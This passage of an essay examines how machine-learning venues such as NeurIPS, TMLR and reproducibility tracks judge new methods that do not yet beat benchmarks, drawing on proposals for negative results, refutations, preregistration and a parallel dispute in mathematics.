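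The difference comes partly from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward after each attempt, and a computer can check a program or a sum immediately. It can't so easily check whether a new research direction was a good idea, and the answer may take years to become clear. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. Others disagree about how to interpret the gap, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

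Even ordinary research work is harder for AI models than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google reported about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but they are large enough to show that the choice of tasks matters.

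AI still seems to be speeding up progress a great deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. Its estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores, so it does not measure whether people are coming to understand the models any faster.

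If agents can tune a method overnight, small gains on a benchmark will take very little effort. Conference reviewers might then value such gains less and explanations more, because explanations would be scarcer. Or they might receive far more papers with small gains and have even less time to read the others. It is too early to tell which will happen.

### The same dispute in mathematics

Mathematics never had leaderboards, but some mathematicians now think AI companies are treating it as one. In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medalists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying it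 until students could learn it from a textbook. If a company announces one solution after another, mathematicians may not have time to do this, and students may lose the problems they used to learn from.

More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections would not hold up over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully understand. Mathematicians could study an AI's proof together, as they have studied that one.

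Nguyen's answer depends on enough people being willing and paid to do the studying, and so does explanatory research in machine learning. Mathematicians at least start with a proof, which gives reasons for its conclusion, even if those reasons are hard to follow. Someone who wants to explain a network's high score has only the network and its training data.

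## How could a venue judge a method that does not yet win?

Reviewers can judge a losing method by whether its inventors correctly predicted something about how it behaves, and by whether its weakness has a cause that somebody could fix. Both tests take longer to check than a score, and both can mislead. Since 2025 NeurIPS has opened several routes for papers without a winning score, but most suit surprising findings, arguments or re-tests of published work. A promising new method that still scores worse than existing ones probably has its best chance at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

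### Predicting a pattern instead of a score

In a position paper, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that reviewers judge the idea behind a piece of work before its score. An *idea* here is a claim about how or why a system behaves, with stated limits on where it applies. A *signature* is a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right. Researchers then build a *tailored experiment* to look for that pattern and to check that it is absent where the idea implies it should be.

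Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates this with a hypothetical study of language models. A mathematical analysis of a single simplified layer implies that the longer a text gets, the more strongly the layer favours the text's main topic. The idea is that full-sized language models do the same. If so, a model's continuation should resemble the prompt more closely in meaning as the prompt gets longer. To measure this, a separate program turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researcher compares the list for the prompt, u, with the list for the continuation, v:

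similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researcher takes prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents that the models have not seen, and tests them on three language models. A flat or falling trend would refute the idea. An older type of network, which lacks the kind of layer in question, serves as a control and should show no trend.

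No method has to outperform another in this study. Diaz-Rodriguez expects that reviewers today would ask for newer models, longer prompts and a better leaderboard score, and replies that if the pattern is already clear at 200 tokens, a bigger experiment would cost much more without explaining more.

Reviewers could still object that a longer prompt gives any competent model more information about the topic, so similarity might rise even in a model without the supposed bias. The older network might show no trend simply because its text is poor. An equally fluent model built without that kind of layer would be a more convincing control.

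Diaz-Rodriguez also discusses the worry that researchers can unconsciously adjust a targeted test until it confirms the explanation they favour, whereas a benchmark is harder to manipulate. The proposed safeguards are clearly specified patterns and controls. These work best when researchers choose the pattern before looking at the data, but a reviewer of the finished paper usually can't check that they did.

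The scheme could still help the inventors of a method that scores worse. Suppose a new speech recogniser gets 14 per cent of words wrong and the best one gets 10 per cent wrong. The inventors think theirs handles brief noises better because it uses longer stretches of sound. They predict that short bursts of noise will double the best system's errors to 20 per cent but raise their own only to about 17, and that steady noise will worsen both systems' results equally. If both predictions come true, reviewers have good evidence that the new recogniser works the way its inventors think. They still don't know whether anyone can remove its other errors.

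### Would experts have guessed the result?

In *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) blame the conferences for mixing work that tries to build better learning systems with work that tries to understand how learning works. They complain that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area and no reviewer guidelines for experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. Reviewers therefore judged such experiments by the standards for building systems, or asked for a theoretical justification. Mathematical theory was the only kind of scientific work that reviewers judged on its own terms.

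The two researchers proposed a subject area for the experimental science of machine learning, with its own best-paper award. The area would cover surprising experiments, general conjectures based on many experiments, and new measuring tools. They compared a good conjecture to Kepler's laws, which described how planets move before anybody could explain why.

To decide whether an experiment is surprising, Nakkiran and Belkin suggest asking whether a reasonable fraction of experts would have predicted its result wrongly. They have in mind something closer to 20 per cent than 99. With that threshold, a reviewer's own reaction is a poor guide. If exactly one expert in five would have been wrong, and a paper has four reviewers picked at random, the chance that none of them would have been wrong is

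0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

So a paper that just meets the standard would surprise none of its reviewers about two times in five. Nakkiran and Belkin therefore ask reviewers not to reject an experiment only because its result didn't surprise them. They also suggest asking whether experts would have believed the opposite result. If most would have believed either result, the experiment has settled something and reviewers should accept the paper.

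Reviewers who know a result can easily persuade themselves that they expected it. A conference could avoid this by describing the experiment and asking reviewers to guess the outcome before they see it. This would take each reviewer a few minutes.

The proposal would not help most people whose method performs worse, though. Nakkiran and Belkin exclude work that mainly aims to improve a technology, because they think it already has enough venues. Few experts would be surprised that a new method had lost to one that people had tuned for years. To qualify, its inventors would have to discover something unexpected about why it lost.

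NeurIPS has since moved some way towards what Nakkiran and Belkin wanted, though it is unclear whether the organisers were responding to them. Its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods, including their limitations.

### Signs that a method may improve

A reviewer could ask for a learning curve to help judge whether a method will get better. Most papers have replaced these curves with a table of final scores. In the invented example below, the new method loses at both sizes the researchers tried, but its errors are falling faster. The last two rows are forecasts.

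| Training examples | Established method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (measured) | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| 100,000 (measured) | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| 10 million, if each tenfold increase removes the same share of errors | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 million, if each tenfold increase gains half as many points as the last | 9.4% | 10.5% |

Both forecasts fit the measurements, but the new method overtakes the old one in only one of them. A bad method has more room to improve, so some of its faster improvement may come only from its poor start. More measurements would help, but each one needs ten times as much data as the last. Researchers who can't afford the next measurement could publish a forecast of its result, and someone with more computers could check it later.

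Another promising sign is that a new method can do a task the leading method can't. Hermansky recommended looking for such tasks in noisy rooms. But authors may try many tasks and report only the one that worked. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on 20 unrelated tasks, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a false lead for the new method, the probability of at least one false lead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The leading method may also fail on a task only because nobody has tuned it for that task. Even a real advantage may not extend to other tasks. Capsule networks did well on overlapping digits but never caught up on photographs.

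Reviewers could also check whether the new method makes different mistakes from the old one, since that persuaded researchers at Microsoft to pursue deep networks for speech. But a useless method makes different mistakes too. Suppose a task has two possible labels and the established method gets 10 per cent of the items wrong. Tossing a coin will give the right answer for about half of those items, so both methods will be wrong on only about 5 per cent of all items. Combining them could halve the errors only if somebody could tell when to trust the coin, which is impossible because the coin contains no information. Authors should therefore build the combined system and report how well it does on held-out data.

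The most useful sign of promise may be a weakness that the authors can trace to a particular cause. Bahdanau and his colleagues traced their translation network's deficit to rare words. They then tested both systems on sentences without such words, which was essential because the established system's score rose on those too. If they had reported only their own improvement, a reviewer could have mistaken an easier test for a better method. Even after a fair comparison, reviewers have to judge whether the weakness can be fixed, and an author who is confident that it can may be wrong.

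### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

Authors who submit to NeurIPS's main track now choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. The types are general, theory, work inspired by a particular use, "Concept & Feasibility" and "Negative Results". Nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

"Concept & Feasibility" is for highly novel ideas whose full scope a single paper can't test. It seems close to what the critics have asked for, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that the bar for significance and originality is high. The idea must have the potential to change how people solve an important class of problems, or how they understand machine learning. Papers must also support their claims strongly, and NeurIPS distinguishes them from workshop papers, which may contain work in progress.

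For "Negative Results", authors must analyse why an experiment didn't turn out as they hoped, not just report that it didn't. The result must also contradict a widely held belief and change how the field approaches a question, but authors don't have to offer a remedy. NeurIPS gives an example that falls short, a proof that a linear classifier can't separate two classes with a curved boundary between them. The result is rigorous and important but not original, because readers already know it or would expect it.

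The inventors of the speech recogniser with 14 per cent errors would struggle to use either type of paper. Their paper would fail as a negative result because hardly anyone expects a new recogniser to beat a heavily tuned one at the first attempt. To qualify as a concept paper, it would need an idea that could change the field, and most useful methods don't look like that at the start. These types therefore mainly help people with an exceptional idea or finding.

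The examples that NeurIPS (2026) gives authors suggest the same thing. For "Concept & Feasibility", the examples are capsule networks and a technique for applying Bayesian statistics to large datasets. Both had encouraging results on at least some tests when they first appeared. For negative results, the examples are a proof that an algorithm generally can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the experiment with random labels that won a prize at ICLR. None of these four papers is mainly about a method that lost to its baselines. All four were also published before the new types existed, so they can't show that the types let in anything new.

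An ordinary method that scores worse than existing ones may have a better chance if it is submitted under the use-inspired type. NeurIPS tells reviewers of these papers to expect datasets other than the usual benchmarks and to consider measures such as interpretability or robustness. A speech recogniser that scores worse on clean speech but works in an ambulance could qualify if ambulance crews need one. Its authors would have to compare it with whatever the crews use now, including tools that involve no machine learning. The use-inspired type doesn't help researchers whose method has no practical use yet.

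Figures on how many papers of each type NeurIPS received and accepted would help show whether the change has made a difference. The organisers planned to tell authors their decisions on 24 September 2026, but they gave no such figures in the October newsletter, and none seem to have appeared by late November. Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell how many of the accepted papers reviewers would have rejected under the general criteria.

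### A journal that asks two questions

TMLR, which opened in 2022, has the criteria best suited to an ordinary method that does not yet win. Its reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The editors tell them not to reject a paper for setting no record or for using a method that isn't novel enough.

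Under these rules, authors need to prove only what they claim. If they claim that their recogniser copes well with brief noises, they have to show that it does, but they don't have to show that it beats the others unless they claim it is the best. A reviewer who thinks a claim goes too far can ask the authors to weaken it, which is often quicker than running more experiments.

The drawback is that "some readers would be interested" is a low standard. A careful study of a method with no future could meet it, and readers have to decide for themselves which papers are worth reading. Authors may also doubt that an employer will value a TMLR paper as much as one at a leading conference.

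NeurIPS has reduced that difference a little by letting researchers present journal papers at the conference. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 such papers for December 2026, 64 of them from TMLR. Most of the titles describe new methods, but some describe investigations, such as why certain networks work better with noise. The list doesn't show how many of the methods lost to a baseline. It is also short compared with the 5,290 papers the main track accepted in 2025.

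### Re-tests and refutations

All 16 papers in NeurIPS's 2026 reproducibility track had already passed review at TMLR. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) runs the track. It began in 2018 as an exercise in repeating published work. Authors are due to present their papers in Sydney on 10 December 2026. Four of the papers re-test just two methods between them, so readers can compare independent tests of the same method. The best-paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind papers from NeurIPS 2025.

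Re-testing old methods can change which new methods count as worse, but it does not provide a place to publish those that still lose. Suppose the best published error rate is 9 per cent, the result of a lucky training run, and that method's true rate is 10 per cent. A new method with a rate of 9.5 per cent will appear worse until someone re-tests the old one and publishes the correct figure.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want conferences to go further and create a track for "Refutations and Critiques". They argue that a conference can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper and has no routine way to attach a correction to it. People who find mistakes therefore post them on social media or say nothing. David Donoho, one of the paper's fourteen authors, had earlier called shared tests machine learning's secret sauce.

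One of their examples concerns an *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Its inventors reported in 2024 that it beat a standard optimiser, but another researcher found that they had tuned the standard one badly. He announced this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field would not value one. In another example, a published critique of a well-known paper received only 2 per cent as many citations as the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, since few people have studied what happens to criticism after publication.

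NeurIPS did not use the proposed name for any of the tracks it described for 2026, but its reproducibility track is accepting similar work. Three of the proposal's authors wrote a paper in that track criticising min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word, and it won one of the track's two outstanding paper awards. This is encouraging for people who write refutations, but the track's 16 papers can cover very little of the work at a conference that accepts thousands.

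### Failures worth reading about

In another paper called *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing more negative results. They distinguish two kinds. In the first, a new method fails to beat existing ones, and in the second, an existing method does worse than people expected. They think the second kind is already easier to publish. Most intermediate methods that perform worse than existing ones would fall into the first kind.

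Karl and colleagues argue mainly that groups waste effort repeating one another's unreported failures. They compare the field to a reinforcement learning program that never receives negative feedback. They also expect that if more people read about an interesting failure, one of them might see how to fix it. They admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results, but say their argument isn't a personal vendetta.

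They define a negative result as one in which the data don't rule out the assumption that the new method is no better than existing ones. A result can meet this definition simply because the test was too small. A useful paper would also report how large an advantage the experiment can exclude, as dark matter physicists do. Suppose a new classifier scores 0.1 points below the baseline, and the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points. The true difference then probably lies between

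−0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.7 and −0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = +0.5

The experiment shows that a two-point advantage is very unlikely, which would be worth knowing if people had hoped for one, but it can't rule out an advantage of 0.3 points. The paper would also need to describe how hard its authors tried to make the method work.

Venues created for such papers have had mixed results. Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had been fairly inactive in recent years. Workshops have done better. The NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was still active when they wrote, and another workshop collects negative results in language processing. But workshop papers usually count for less when people apply for jobs, so a doctoral student has only a weak reason to spend months on one that explains a failure.

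The same paper cites an economic model by Bobtcheff and others, in which publishing negative results benefits the competing researchers as well as society, provided the winner doesn't take everything. When the first group to succeed gets nearly all the credit, a group that reports a dead end mostly helps its rivals. Competition for a benchmark record is often close to winner-take-all, which suggests that allowing researchers to publish failures may not be enough to get them to do it.

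### Reviewing before anyone knows the result

A venue can stop reviewers from favouring winning methods by having them decide before the results exist. In this arrangement, often called a *registered report*, authors first submit their question, method and plan for analysing the data. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper however the experiment turns out. The authors then run the experiment, and reviewers check only that they followed the plan and interpreted the results sensibly.

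Psychology journals have tried registered reports, which are accepted before the results are known, on a reasonable scale. Anne Scheel and two colleagues found in 2021 that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers in their sample supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which could explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the usual system hides many failures.

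NeurIPS has hosted a workshop on *preregistration*, in which researchers commit to a plan before they run an experiment, but Karl and colleagues write that the practice has not caught on in machine learning. They blame the field's speed and its need for flexibility. Someone developing a new method may change it several times a day in response to results, so a plan that reviewers approved in January could be useless by March. Preregistration is also hard to trust, because many experiments take only an afternoon and researchers could run one secretly, then register the plan only if they liked the result.

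Preregistration would suit a large comparison of finished methods better than a method still in development, because in a comparison the researchers can specify the models, the datasets and the amount of tuning in advance. It could also suit an expensive final test of a promising method. If a method is still in development, reviewers would have to approve a plan even though they expect the method to lose to existing ones, and they might reject the plan instead of the finished paper.

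### Can the reviewers cope?

The main objection to all these proposals is that reviewers are already overloaded and looser criteria would bring them more weak papers. If looser criteria had raised NeurIPS's 2025 submissions by a tenth, the conference would have needed about 8,600 more reviews, at four per paper. These reviews would also have been harder to write, because reviewers could not have relied on a winning test score to judge the papers.

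The first NeurIPS track for position papers, in 2025, shows how judging papers without test scores can go wrong. NeurIPS (2025) reports that the track received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 it considered, about 8 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent in the main track. Many reviewers were unsure what to look for, and more than expected failed to finish or stopped replying. The organisers had to find emergency reviewers and missed their own deadline, after warning authors to prepare to submit elsewhere.

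The organisers had decided to accept only a few papers so that they could give each more publicity, and they rejected some that had high scores, so the low acceptance rate does not mean that the papers were weak. They now think that future tracks should accept more. The low rate still shows that a new kind of paper needs trained reviewers and clear examples from the start, and that a conference can add a new track without making it easy to get into.

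Among supporters of reform, Nakkiran and Belkin think that publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm, while suppressing a surprising one does a lot. That is probably true for readers, who can skip a dull paper, but reviewers have to read it. Diaz-Rodriguez would tell reviewers not to demand larger models and more datasets when a small experiment already answers the question. This could save authors a good deal of work, since unjustified requests for extra experiments were the most common type of lazy criticism that Purkayastha and colleagues found. It would save reviewers less, because they would have to judge whether the small experiment is well designed.

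Schaeffer and colleagues would leave the first round of reviewing roughly as it is and put more effort into correcting mistakes afterwards. People who volunteer to examine a paper for months are more likely to find a deep flaw than reviewers who have a few weeks and many other papers to read. Later correction makes it less risky to accept doubtful work, although someone still has to review the refutations.

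AI makes the objection stronger. The organisers of the 2026 position track considered AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review, so they required authors to write their papers substantially themselves (NeurIPS, 2026). The risk is especially high for negative results, because there are far more ways to build a losing method than a winning one, and an AI agent could try hundreds in a week and write up every one. A rule that welcomed every competent report of a failure could overwhelm reviewers. That is a good reason for NeurIPS to set a high bar, even though it also excludes modest papers by people with a promising method.
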